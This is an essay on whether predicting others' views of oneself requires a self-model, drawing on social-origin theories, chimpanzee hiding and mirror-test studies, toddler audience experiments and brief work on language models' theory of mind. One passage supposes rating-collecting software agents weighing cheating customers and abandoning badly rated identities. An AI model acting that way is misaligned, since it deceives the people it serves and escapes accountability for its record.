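# Does Predicting How Others See You Require a Model of Yourself?

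## The claim that being modelled by others makes agents model themselves

A self-model is information that an agent holds and uses about its own traits, states or likely behaviour. This broad definition covers a robot that stores the length of its arm and checks that number before reaching for a cup. It also covers a woman who knows she talks too fast when nervous, and slows down.

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about why minds represent themselves. One plausible answer is that an animal has to keep track of its own body in order to move. Social-origin theories instead hold that self-representation arose from dealing with other minds, or in order to deal with them. In an early version, the sociologists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead argued that people learn who they are from how others seem to see them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply a version of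 this idea to AI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They argue that an agent can predict other agents accurately only if it accounts for the beliefs they are forming about it, and that this gives it a reason to model itself as one more part of the world.

### The argument, step by step

Take a candidate at a job interview.

1. An agent's payoff depends on how others respond to it. The candidate gets the job only if the interviewer offers it.
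2. Their response depends on what they believe about the agent. The interviewer makes an offer if she thinks the candidate is able and likely to stay.
3. Predicting the response therefore pays, and so it pays the agent to represent the beliefs behind it.
4. Those beliefs are about the agent.
5. So the agent comes to have a self-model.

The first two steps are hard to deny for any creature that lives among others, and there is some evidence for the third. Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reason that people who think their outcomes depend on someone's impression of them should be highly motivated to learn and control that impression. Knowing it does seem to be useful. *No expectation, no disappointment* (Renier, Kleinlogel and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies, two on interviews and one on résumés, with between 49 and 135 participants each. Recruiters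 were less willing to hire applicants who misjudged the impression they had made, though applicants who underestimated a recruiter's good opinion did better than those who overestimated it. These are associations, and general social skill could produce both the accurate guesses and the recruiters' willingness to hire.

### What the candidate has to represent

Theory of mind, or mindreading, means attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to an agent in order to predict it. Psychologists classify such thoughts by how many levels of mental states they contain, as in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*. "The job is in Leeds" is a zero-order thought because it is only about the world. "She knows the job is in Leeds" is first-order. A second-order thought represents what one agent believes about another agent's mental states, as when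 a job candidate thinks, "She believes that I want to live in Leeds."

A metaperception is a belief about how others perceive oneself. Some metaperceptions require a higher order of theory of mind than others. If a job candidate thinks of an interviewer, "She thinks I am inexperienced," the candidate is attributing to her one belief, which is about the candidate, so first-order theory of mind is enough. "She thinks I only want the salary" is second-order, because the interviewer's belief is about a desire. An agent could form the first kind of metaperception without being able to form the second.

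Metaperceptions can also affect behaviour when they are wrong. *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* (Tsankova and Tair, 2021) gives the example of a student, Jane, who leaves her new supervisor's office sure that the professor thinks she is incompetent, when the professor actually thinks she is clever. Jane may then work harder to prove the professor wrong, or she may start to behave as if she were incompetent.

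Jane's case also shows that a metaperception is not automatically a self-model. It contains a picture of Jane, but she attributes that picture to someone else and could reject it. The metaperception alone does not give her information that she uses as information about herself.

### Where the argument can fail

The third step slides from "predicting the response pays" to "the agent represents the beliefs behind the response". Write *a* for what the agent does, *b* for what the other party comes to believe about it, and *r(b)* for the response that this belief produces. The expected payoff of *a* is

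V(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) · u(a, r(b)).

V(a) is the sum of the payoffs *u* under each possible belief, each weighted by how likely the action is to produce that belief. An agent that estimates P(b | a) has a metaperception, even if a crude one. But an agent can also learn V(a) directly, with the beliefs averaged out, by trying actions and recording what each one earned. After forty interviews, a job candidate may have learned that short answers lead to offers, even if she has never considered what interviewers think of those answers.

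Model-free reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems by reward, works this way. Meulemans and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, roughly "do more of what worked well in the past". They also explain that it struggles around other agents because those agents are learning too, which makes the past a poor guide. In the formula, P(b | a) and r(b) keep changing, and an agent that has stored only V has nothing to recompute it from. This answers the objection well when partners change, but habit may do just as well when partners and rules stay the same.

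Researchers who study animal and human minds call the same difficulty Povinelli's problem, after the comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* (Borg, 2018) illustrates it with the example of Jill, who is red-faced, in running clothes and filling a glass at the tap. An onlooker may infer that she is thirsty and predict that she will drink. Or the onlooker may predict this directly from her clothes, her face and the glass, without attributing thirst to her, which Borg calls smart behaviour reading. Because an onlooker can attribute mental states only on the basis of observable cues, a rule about those cues could always have produced the same prediction, and parsimony seems to favour the rule. Borg resists this conclusion for humans. She grants that people read behaviour, but argues that this lets them predict actions only against a background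 of attributed mental states.

She also describes an experiment that shows how easy it is to overdiagnose mindreading. People are slower to count the dots in a pictured room when a figure in the room faces only some of them, as if they were involuntarily tracking what the figure sees. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same delay.

The same worry applies to language models. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tests. Its scores rose steeply on the kinds of test it had trained on, but the skill did not carry over to other kinds. Oddly, training on lower-order questions gave the best result on an unseen higher-order test, which suggests that the model had learned patterns in how the questions were built.

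The evidence from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, is harder to interpret. They had language models negotiate in 160 pairs over five issues, and gave each model a private table of what each issue was worth to it. Afterwards they asked each model which issue its partner thought the model valued most. The answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was itself correct only 51.2% of the time (guessing would give 20%). Some of this agreement may be real second-order success, since the beliefs being matched were so often wrong. But both negotiators had the same transcript, so a model that reported whatever the transcript suggested would often agree with its partner without representing the partner's mind at all. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they follow the partner's mind.

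Suppose the agent does represent others' beliefs. The fourth step correctly says that these beliefs are about the agent, but the agent may not know that. If the candidate glimpses a note on the interviewer's desk that reads "Number 3: clever, will leave within a year," she can predict that Number 3 will get no offer. But unless she realises that she is Number 3, she has no reason to mention in her next answer that she plans to stay. She lacks what philosophers call a de se representation, which represents something as being about oneself, as thoughts expressed with "I" do.

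An agent can learn what others think of it without realising that they are thinking about it. *A Philosophical Perspective* distinguishes two ways of learning the same fact about oneself. I can feel that my legs are crossed, or I can look and see that they are. I can't be mistaken about whose legs they are if I feel them, but I can if I look, because I have to identify the legs as mine. Learning other people's views of me is like looking, so an agent that gathers such views still has to work out which of the individuals under discussion it is. For example, a program might keep a table of what every player believes about every other player, with one row for the program itself, and treat that row exactly like the rest.

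The last step is also weak, because "a self-model" can mean very little. The candidate seems ambitious to the interviewer, careless to her sister and dependable to her old employer. She could use a separate picture of herself with each of them and drop it afterwards. The argument so far gives no reason to expect an integrated self-model, meaning a single lasting one that draws on many sources and serves many tasks. Edwardes, in *The Origins of Self*, firmly believes that self-awareness has a social origin, but in *The self-model* he says that the models others offer us vary too widely to merge, and that we hold several and treat one at a time as valid.

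*Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers software agents that sell services and collect ratings. A good rating brings future customers, so the agent has to weigh that future income against what it could gain by cheating now. If new identities are easy to create, it may be able to abandon a name with bad ratings and start again under another. Such an agent needs to estimate what its current name is worth, but it does not obviously need a lasting model of itself.

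The three weaknesses turn into questions for any particular case:

1. Did the agent represent another's view of it, or only learn which behaviour brings reward?
2. Did it take the one viewed to be itself?
3. Did it have an integrated self-model, or several separate and short-lived ones?

### Which model comes first

People, at least, do connect their ideas of how different others see them, though perhaps not in the way the argument needs. Kenny and DePaulo pooled eight studies with 569 participants in which each person met or lived with several others, rated them and guessed how they would rate him or her in return. People thought that everyone saw them in much the same way. On average, 55% of the variation in guesses about traits came from the person guessing, and almost none from the person whose opinion was being guessed. The guesses also followed self-ratings closely, with the weakest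 correlation at .51 after correction for measurement error. Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people work out how others see them mainly from how they see themselves, and hardly at all from feedback.

The accuracy figures fit that reading. For traits, the correlation between how people thought others in general saw them and how others did see them averaged .51. It averaged only .13 when people judged how one particular person's view of them differed from the rest. One of the eight studies used mock interviews, where applicants should pay close attention to the interviewer if the argument is right. Their judgments of which interviewer saw them more favourably were almost unrelated to the interviewers' actual views, with a correlation of −.07.

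Later findings give more support to the idea that people track others' views. According to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, people have some insight into how others see them that goes beyond their own self-image, especially for visible traits such as extraversion. *ARRMA*, a paper on how pairs of people judge each other, cites an experiment in which students followed a script for how to behave towards a partner and still predicted how the partner judged them. A fixed self-image cannot explain these predictions, because the script dictated the students' behaviour, but watching their own behaviour could.

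The dependence could run in either direction. On a self-first account, the agent has a self-model and applies it to others. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a robot controller, the Consequence Engine, that predicts the results of the robot's own actions and uses this to predict what another agent will do. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* takes a similar approach to metaperception, with a simulated agent that uses its view of itself to estimate how a partner sees it. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey likewise describes our ancestors as learning to understand others by modelling others' feelings in themselves.

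On an other-first account, an agent models others first and later uses the same abilities to model itself. Edwardes takes this view, as does *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down*, which holds that pressure from caregivers and peers leads children to apply to themselves the mindreading skills they first used on other people.

I doubt that self-first evidence would refute the social argument, even if that evidence were much stronger. If guessing your view of me takes a self-model as input, then needing to guess your view means needing a good self-model. Social pressure could therefore enlarge a self-model that first served for moving about. Strong self-first evidence would instead refute the more ambitious claim that agents had no self-model until other minds gave them a reason to build one.

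### Origin, development and task demand

Some social-origin theories are claims about evolution, so comparisons between species bear on them. Edwardes thinks that awareness of others is old and widespread among primates, while self-awareness came from sharing models of one another, which only humans appear to do. Sedikides, Skowronski and Dunbar (2006), in *When and Why Did the Human Self Evolve?*, say that the evolved self includes ideas about how others perceive one's behaviour.

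Other claims are about childhood, where the main evidence is the order in which abilities appear, and that evidence is incomplete. *Desires and beliefs* notes that researchers understand first-order reasoning well but have not established a precise sequence for how children develop second-order reasoning about emotions, desires and beliefs.

A claim about task demand is a claim that any agent, whatever its history, needs a self-model to do a certain task well. This kind of claim matters most for AI, and Meulemans and colleagues give the most developed version. Their agents predict their own future actions along with everything else. Suppose two identical copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to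 defect. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects the copy to match it, so it cooperates. The proofs concern idealised agents, some of which weigh every computable universe, so they show what self-prediction can add but not whether a practical agent could do without it. The self-model is also thin, since it has to predict the agent's actions but need not describe its character.

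One of these claims can be false while the other is true. A single program that negotiates very well without a self-model would refute the claim that negotiation requires one, but it would not be evidence about how humans evolved.

Eleven cases test the argument. The first four concern animals and people: chimpanzees that hide from rivals and recognise themselves in mirrors, children who notice that someone is watching, adults who misreport their own reasons, and a shopper who follows a trail of mess without knowing that he is making it. The others are mostly artificial or formal: networks that predict their own attention, game-playing agents that model their opponents' expectations, helping games that depend on reputation, the Diplomacy program Cicero, negotiators and persuaders who need others to believe them, language models tested on their knowledge of others and themselves, and whole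 societies of language-model agents.

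## Chimpanzees that hide from rivals and recognise themselves in mirrors

The evolutionary version of the social argument began with a puzzle about apes, which reason far better in laboratories than their lives in the wild seem to require. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) recalls that during two months with gorillas in the Virunga mountains, he thought no animal in the forest had a simpler life. They had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Even chimpanzees' impressive techniques, such as fishing termites out of a mound with a probe, seem to depend more on practice than on reasoning. When the anthropologist Geza Teleki tried termite fishing, he could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it in, and had to copy an experienced chimpanzee.

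Humphrey argued that apes need their intellect for dealing with one another. A rival changes tactics in response to what an ape does, whereas a termite mound stays much the same while the ape works out how to exploit it. He compared social life to chess, in which a player has to plan several moves ahead and prepare for each possible reply. He also thought that the pressure would reinforce itself. An animal's competitors belong to its own breeding population, so if cunning brings more offspring, the next generation of competitors will be more cunning too. This process would stop only when animals could no longer spare the time for their disputes.

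### Do more sociable primates have bigger brains?

If Humphrey is right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. He admitted that wolves, which have complex societies, might be less intelligent than this predicts, and that orangutans, which have simple ones, might be more intelligent. He also admitted that there was no agreed way to measure intelligence or social complexity.

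In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected related work under the name "Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis", which holds that primate intelligence evolved largely for outmanoeuvring and cooperating with group members. Their evidence included field reports of tactical deception, meaning behaviour that benefits an animal by misleading others. For example, a low-ranking monkey that finds food may hold back the call that would attract a dominant one. But it could learn to do this simply because it has lost food after calling in the past.

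Robin Dunbar replaced Humphrey's vague quantities with two that researchers could measure. In 1992 he reported that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, live in larger groups. According to his social brain hypothesis, this is because keeping track of relationships takes mental work. He extended the trend to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 150.

Later analyses have cast doubt on this relation. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while group size and other measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it may take a better memory, but it also supplies more energy to run a brain. The same year Lauren Powell and colleagues found that the effect of group size depended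 on which dataset they used. A 2018 model by Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner produced a human-sized brain when about 60% of the problems individuals faced were ecological and most of the rest involved cooperation. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated Dunbar's number in 2021, one of their methods gave a range from 4 to 520 people.

These results count against the claim that social competition enlarged primate brains in general. They are weaker evidence about whether it produced self-models, because group size is a poor measure of how hard one's companions are to predict, and nobody knows how much larger a brain must be to support a self-model. For the same reasons, even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size would have done little to show that competition produced self-models.

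### The inner eye

The 1976 paper was about intellect and contained little about self-models. Humphrey made the connection in a lecture, *The uses of consciousness* (1987). He asks the audience to imagine an intelligent animal whose brain takes in information and makes decisions but has no picture of its own workings. The animal then evolves an "inner eye", a sense organ directed at its own brain. Like other sense organs, it gives a selective picture, in this case of moods, wants and reasons.

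According to Humphrey, humans have such an organ because each has to be a "natural psychologist". A person looks into her own mind, sees how jealousy works there, and guesses what a jealous neighbour will do. This works partly because human brains are alike. But an inner picture of nerve cells and molecules would also be true of other people, and it would be useless for predicting them. Humphrey therefore thought natural selection kept the kind of self-description that best explains other people's behaviour. He doubted that most animals have one, though he made a tentative exception for great apes.

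Humphrey's is a social-origin theory because it treats the self-model as a tool for predicting others. But the job candidate needs a self-model because the interviewer has beliefs about her, whereas Humphrey's natural psychologist would benefit from the inner eye even while watching people through a keyhole, when nobody had any beliefs about the watcher.

Humphrey (2007) later qualified the emphasis on reading minds. *The society of selves* still treats mindreading as important to humans, but argues that people ultimately remain closed to one another and that this privacy may have its own benefits. This view is closer to the case of the job candidate, who gains partly from what the interviewer cannot see.

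### Hiding from a human competitor

Chimpanzees also gain from not being seen. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, tested eight of them at Leipzig Zoo. A man sat in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on either side of him. The chimpanzee started opposite him and could walk round to either side and reach in through a hole. In warm-up sessions, the apes learned that he would pull the food away if they tried to take it. The experimenters then varied what he could see and counted how often each ape approached on the side where he was less able to see it. An ape choosing at random would do this half the time.

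| Less visible side | More visible side | Average share of approaches on the less visible side |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the man's back | In front of his face and chest | 81% (79% in a repeat) |
| Where his chest pointed | Where his face pointed | 67% |
| Behind an opaque barrier | Behind a transparent barrier | 71% |
| Behind two opaque barriers | No opaque barrier | 80% |
| Behind one solid barrier | Behind two half-size barriers with gaps | 77% |

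Seven of the eight chimpanzees hid more often than expected by chance when Hare and colleagues pooled the conditions. The eighth, Robert, the only adult male, hid at the start of each session but then began displaying or begging in full view. The difference between opaque and transparent barriers was not statistically significant for the whole group, because two apes always avoided the opaque barrier, even when the man was out of the room. The other six preferred the opaque barrier when he was there.

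The apes do not seem to have learned to hide during the experiment. They hid on their first trials and did not improve with practice. In half of the conditions the man removed the food whichever side they chose, so hiding did not help them get it.

Some apes also took detours, first walking away from the food and then coming back to it out of the man's sight. In the test of body orientation, six of the eight did this at least once, in about 15% of trials on average. None did it when the man had left the room, or in the last test, where the position of the barriers made a detour pointless.

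In a follow-up, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006), the apes could reach either side of the booth unseen. They then had to put an arm through a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and preferred the opaque one. In a second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the human looked away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. The apes preferred the silent one.

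Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) report a contrary result in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear*. When chimpanzees competed for food, they ignored whether a rival had heard the experimenter hiding it. Perhaps apes can track the noise they make themselves without tracking what a rival has learned from other noises. Or they may have learned only that noise brings trouble.

### "He sees me", or a rule about barriers

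The simplest alternative to mindreading is a rule such as "take the path on which you can't see your competitor's face". An ape that followed this rule would often end up hidden without considering what the competitor could see. Hare and colleagues tested the rule with the half-size barriers. The apes chose the solid barrier, although the rule gave them no reason to prefer it, because they could avoid seeing the man's face behind either type. The rule also didn't favour either side when the man's face and chest pointed different ways, because his face was visible from both.

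However, one can always propose a better behaviour rule. "Keep something solid between his eyes and your body" fits almost everything the apes did, and an ape could have learned it over years of losing food to others. This is Povinelli's problem again. Call and Tomasello (2008) reply that behaviour rules work in familiar or very similar situations, whereas an animal that understands others' goals can also predict their behaviour in new ones. But it is hard to decide what counts as new for an adult chimpanzee that has competed for food all its life.

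A stronger test gives animals different experiences of the same kind of object. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let apes try out a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, and for others it was see-through from close up. The apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while an actor stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked towards where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about visible cues cannot explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to predict someone else's behaviour, much as Humphrey's theory would suggest. But the experiment tested predictions about an actor's view of an object, so it doesn't show whether apes can predict how others see them.

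Other evidence suggests that apes' understanding is more limited. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), low-ranking chimpanzees were more likely to go for food when a dominant rival had not seen where it was. But Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) list several earlier tests that chimpanzees failed. When two people pointed to different hiding places, chimpanzees did not favour the person who had watched the food being hidden. They also failed a non-verbal test of false belief that five-year-old children passed easily.

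If an ape behind a barrier represents what the man can see, then "He can see me" is a metaperception, but about the simplest one possible. The ape needs to know where its body is and whether the man can see it from the booth. It does not need any idea of what the man thinks it is like, which fits with apes' apparent indifference to their reputations.

Hare and colleagues suggest that the apes took detours to conceal their attempt to hide. If so, they cared what the man thought they were doing. Hare and colleagues also suggest that detours were rare because a trick works best when nobody expects it. But detours would also be rare if most apes did not understand the trick, or if walking away was just an occasional way of reaching a hidden path.

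Hiding does not show whether an ape can identify itself either. An ape behind a barrier can feel which body is its own, but in front of a mirror it has to find out by looking.

### The mirror test

In 1976 Humphrey asked how recognising its own reflection could be useful to an ape. The psychologist Gordon Gallup, in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, describes the 1970 experiment that raised the question. He put young chimpanzees in separate cages and gave each a full-length mirror for ten days. *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026) reports that there were four chimpanzees, all born in the wild. At first they threatened and called to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from their teeth and make faces.

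Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted a red mark above one eye and on the opposite ear, using a dye they could not smell or feel. After they woke, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not touch the marks when first given one. Monkeys also failed the test, and one macaque showed no convincing sign of recognising itself even after more than 2,400 hours with a mirror.

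Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, doubted Gallup's evidence. Gallup had always tested the apes without the mirror first, so they might have touched their faces more in the second period simply because the anaesthetic was wearing off. He had also published only group totals, so readers could not tell how many individuals had passed. In a later study by other researchers, only one of eleven chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror than without.

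Heyes asked for a comparison between marked and unmarked parts of the face, and Povinelli and colleagues made one in a 1997 experiment. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and mostly soon after the mirror appeared. If recovery from the anaesthetic had caused the touching, they should have touched both sides of their faces, and more often as time went on. The anaesthetic is therefore a poor explanation for the chimpanzees' success.

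Heyes's other objection is harder to answer. She argues that even an ape that does use a mirror to inspect its body need not have a concept of itself. Gallup replies that the ape could not work out whose reflection it was seeing unless it already had a sense of its own identity. The ape does seem to need some kind of self-model, because it has to match the movements it sees with those it feels, but a model of its body would be enough for that. It could pass the mirror test without any idea of its own character or of how other chimpanzees regard it.

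### Chimpanzees raised alone

The mirror test matters to the social argument mainly because of a second experiment. In 1971 Gallup and three colleagues tested Cooley and Mead's idea that a self-image depends on others' views. They compared wild-born chimpanzees with laboratory-born ones that had lost their mothers soon after birth and grown up without companions. Heyes counts four successful animals in this study, aged between three and six. The wild-born group touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated group, who touched theirs no more than wild-born animals did without a mirror. The isolated chimpanzees were interested in the mirror and stared at it throughout the experiment, while the wild-born ones gradually lost interest.

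Gallup's group also tested another three isolated chimpanzees, and none recognised itself. They then housed two of the three together for three months. Both began to show signs of self-recognition, while the one still living alone did not. Gallup took this as support for Cooley and Mead, reasoning that the pair had now had a chance to see themselves from another chimpanzee's point of view.

He acknowledged other explanations. A chimpanzee that has never met another one has no reason to find it odd that the "stranger" in the mirror copies its movements. Isolation might also have slowed the animals' learning in general, or made them too anxious in a new situation to show what they could do. Isolation is also known to damage primates' sexual behaviour, so failing one more test is not good evidence of a specific problem with the self.

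The improvement in two of the chimpanzees is not conclusive, because a cagemate provides play, touch, exercise and another chimpanzee's body to look at, as well as a point of view. To separate these from the effect that Cooley and Mead had in mind, an experimenter would need to compare apes whose companions responded to them with apes that could only watch others. The sample is also very small. According to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, only a quarter to a third of non-human animals pass the test on average. At those rates, three ordinary animals would all fail between 30% and 42% of the time. Chimpanzees may do better than average, but failing the test is still weak evidence about any individual chimpanzee.

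Comparisons between species do not favour the social explanation either. Orangutans, the least sociable of the great apes, pass, while most gorillas fail even though they live in family groups. Baboons live in large troops with complicated relationships, but they failed even after 250 hours with a mirror and an attempt to train one of them with raisins. Company could still be necessary for self-recognition, but it is not sufficient.

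Gallup later argued, with Anderson and Shillito, that mindreading is a by-product of self-awareness, since an animal that knows its own mental states can use them to guess at those of others. Humphrey's view of the inner eye is similar, but he adds that natural selection favoured it for understanding others. If Gallup is right, animals that recognise themselves should also be better at understanding others.

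*Mirror self-recognition and its relationship to social cognition in chimpanzees* (Krachun, Lurz and colleagues, 2019) reports the first direct test of this link. Chimpanzees that passed the mark test did significantly better on a set of social tasks than those that failed. Krachun and colleagues conclude that the abilities to understand oneself and others have closely connected evolutionary origins. A correlation within one species is limited evidence for that conclusion. A chimpanzee that is calmer around experimenters, or more willing to pay attention, could do better on both kinds of test.

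## Children who notice that they are being watched

The idea that Gallup tested on isolated chimpanzees came from two writers who were mainly interested in people. In *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902), Cooley described the "looking-glass self", which has three parts. A person imagines how she appears to someone else, imagines how that person judges her appearance, and then feels something such as pride or shame. For example, a boy with a new haircut may imagine that a classmate has noticed it, imagine that she finds it ridiculous, and blush.

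Cooley admitted that the mirror was a poor metaphor for the second part, because mirrors don't judge. He also observed that the feeling depends on who is looking. A man may boast to one acquaintance about a sharp business deal and be ashamed to mention it to another.

The boy's guess about his classmate is a metaperception, and his blush suggests that he takes it to be about himself. Cooley assumed that people make this connection but did not explain how.

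Mead offered more of a mechanism in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), which his editor assembled after his death, largely from students' lecture notes. People hear their own words much as their listeners do, so they can react to themselves as a listener would. Children practise this by taking roles, at first one at a time, such as a mother or a shopkeeper. Later, in a game like baseball, a child must remember what all the other players expect of her, and the rules tie these expectations together. Mead called the combined attitude of a team or community the "generalised other". The "me" is the set of others' attitudes that a person has adopted, and the "I" is her response to them. When a woman is tempted to jump a queue, the disapproval she feels from people in general is the "me", and her response, whether she jumps the queue or not, is the "I".

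If Mead is right, there is some reason to expect an integrated self-model, because the child learns to see herself from one shared point of view. Cooley's account gives less reason to expect one, because his businessman has a different reflection in every acquaintance.

Both of these accounts require the child to work out what others think, whereas in Edwardes's account other people tell her. Humans use language to share their models of one another, so a child constantly hears herself described. Edwardes distinguishes seven selves. Six are models, including the self that others believe me to be, the self that I believe me to be, and the self that I want others to believe me to be. The seventh is an "actual self" that is hidden from awareness. His route to a self-model requires less mindreading than Cooley's. A girl whose father keeps calling her shy does not need to infer his opinion, though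 she does need to understand that "you" means her.

### Toddlers with a remote-controlled robot

Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) looked for the earliest signs that children care how others judge them. They ran four studies with 144 children aged 14 to 24 months, according to Neuroscience News' *Toddlers Care What Others Think*.

In the first study, a researcher showed each of 49 children how to work a toy robot with a remote control. The child then played with it while she either watched with a blank face or faced away, apparently reading a magazine. The children were more likely to explore the toy when she wasn't looking.

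The second study, with 31 children, used two remotes. The researcher smiled and sounded delighted after using one, and frowned and said "Uh-oh!" after using the other. When she watched, the children made more use of the remote she had liked. When she turned to her magazine, they made more use of the one she had disliked. In a control study with 30 children, she reacted neutrally to both remotes, and this pattern disappeared. Finally, 34 children saw two researchers disagree about a single remote. They pressed it more when the one who had liked it was watching.

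Botto's (2016) thesis, *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*, gives more detail on what appear to be the first two studies. The evidence that children switched between remotes is statistically modest. They used the disliked remote more behind the researcher's back, and Botto counts this difference as significant, but it just misses the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The difference between the whole pattern and that of a control group was narrowly significant (p = .041).

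Fear of the disliked remote can't explain the pattern, because the children happily used it when the researcher looked away. They also didn't learn the pattern during the test, because she kept a neutral face and gave no feedback. But toddlers have already spent more than a year with adults who smile and frown. The rule "do what she likes while she is looking" could have worked well for them at home, and it works with two researchers as well as with one.

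Even a toddler who predicts the researcher's opinion may not be predicting her opinion of him. She had frowned after pressing the button herself, so he may expect her to dislike the way the robot moves, whoever makes it move. That is a belief about her attitude to a toy. It becomes a metaperception only if he thinks she will also disapprove of him for pressing the button.

### Embarrassment

Embarrassment is better evidence that a child takes the attention to be about herself. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Lewis and three colleagues gave toddlers the mirror test, and complimented them lavishly or asked them to dance. Those who recognised themselves in the mirror were more likely to look embarrassed, but no more likely to be wary of a stranger. Lewis concluded that children need an idea of themselves before they can be embarrassed. He later distinguished this early embarrassment, a reaction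 to being the centre of attention, from a kind that appears at about three, when children can judge themselves against a standard.

If Lewis is right, a child who changes her behaviour for an audience out of self-consciousness should also pass the mirror test. Botto's first study seemed to confirm this. Children who passed the test pressed the button an average of 8.1 times when the researcher ignored them and 5.4 times when she watched, while those who failed showed no such difference. But the children who passed were also older. In the second study, which took age into account, passing the mirror test did not predict which children would change their behaviour for the audience.

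A later experiment, reported in *Emergence and Cognitive Correlates of Evaluative Audience Perception* (Botto, 2020), tested 59 children aged 14 to 27 months for a sense of themselves as something others can observe, theory of mind, and an understanding of norms. Children counted as having this sense of themselves if they passed the mirror test or used words such as "me" and "mine". Only children who showed all three abilities changed remotes according to whether the researcher was watching. On average, they pressed the approved remote 4.6 times when she watched and 1.9 times when she didn't, and the disapproved remote 1.6 times when she watched and 5.0 times when she didn't. Scores on a test of spatial memory did not predict the effect, so general cleverness is an unlikely explanation. But only about ten children had all three abilities, and a sense of self alone did not predict the effect.

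Botto sets out three explanations. The first, which she prefers and which is closest to Lewis's, is that children need the abilities before they can care about others' judgements. The second is that an early wish for approval may drive children to learn about minds, norms and themselves, as a social-origin theory would say. The third is that all of them may depend on some other ability that develops at the same time, such as imagining how things could be different. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because it tested each child at only one age. Following children from their first birthday might show which comes first.

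Cooley's theory also implies that an audience should strengthen both pride and shame in older people. Riddell, Nikolić and Kret (2025), in *Putting the Social in Emotions*, filmed 71 children aged about three to five, 71 aged about eight to ten, and 73 adults. Each sang a song and solved a puzzle that the experimenter falsely described as very difficult, and then received praise. They later watched the recordings, either alone or beside two researchers. All three age groups blushed more with an audience while watching themselves sing, as measured by cheek temperature. The older children and adults also reported more embarrassment. But the effect on blushing was small, and the audience did not affect pride.

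This is less of a problem for Cooley than it seems. The puzzle recording produced signs of embarrassment about as often as signs of pride, so it was a poor test of pride. The people who watched alone also knew that cameras were recording their faces, so they had good reason to imagine an observer, which is all Cooley's theory requires.

### Who is ashamed?

The philosopher Dan Zahavi objects that all such accounts overlook an earlier form of self-awareness. To feel ashamed when someone stares at her, a girl has to understand that she is the one he is staring at. She could work this out by comparing the person he sees with a description of herself, but she would first have to know that the description was of her. If that knowledge came from another comparison, the same problem would arise. So at some point she must be aware of herself without having to identify herself.

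Zahavi argues that this awareness is part of experience itself. When the girl has a headache, she feels it as hers without having to work out whose it is. He calls this first-person character of experience the minimal self, and holds that it exists before any social self. He accepts that shame shows people something about themselves that they could not discover alone. He objects only to the claim that other people's views create the self from nothing.

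Constructivists, who think the self is a social product, can answer by separating experience from self-representation, as Mead did. He thought that an animal or a baby could feel pain without having a self, because having a self meant being able to treat oneself as an object. A constructivist can therefore grant that every pain is felt by someone and still say that a baby in pain does not yet represent herself.

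A baby may need only control of her body to recognise that her father is looking at her. When she crawls to the left, his eyes follow, so she can learn that he is looking at the body she is moving. This requires a simple model of her body, which babies seem to have from birth. In 1997 Rochat and Susan Hespos found that when newborns were touched on the cheek, they turned towards an experimenter's finger about three times as often as towards their own hand.

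The constructivist answer can explain how the girl knows whom her father is looking at, but only by assuming that she has a self-model she did not get from him. She might still learn what she is like from other people, such as whether she is shy, clever or kind. Zahavi's objection does not apply to that part of Cooley and Mead's theory.

### Sharing and stealing

In a 2018 Emory University press release, Rochat says there is something "specifically human" about how strategically people control others' gaze. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) compared humans and chimpanzees directly in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*.

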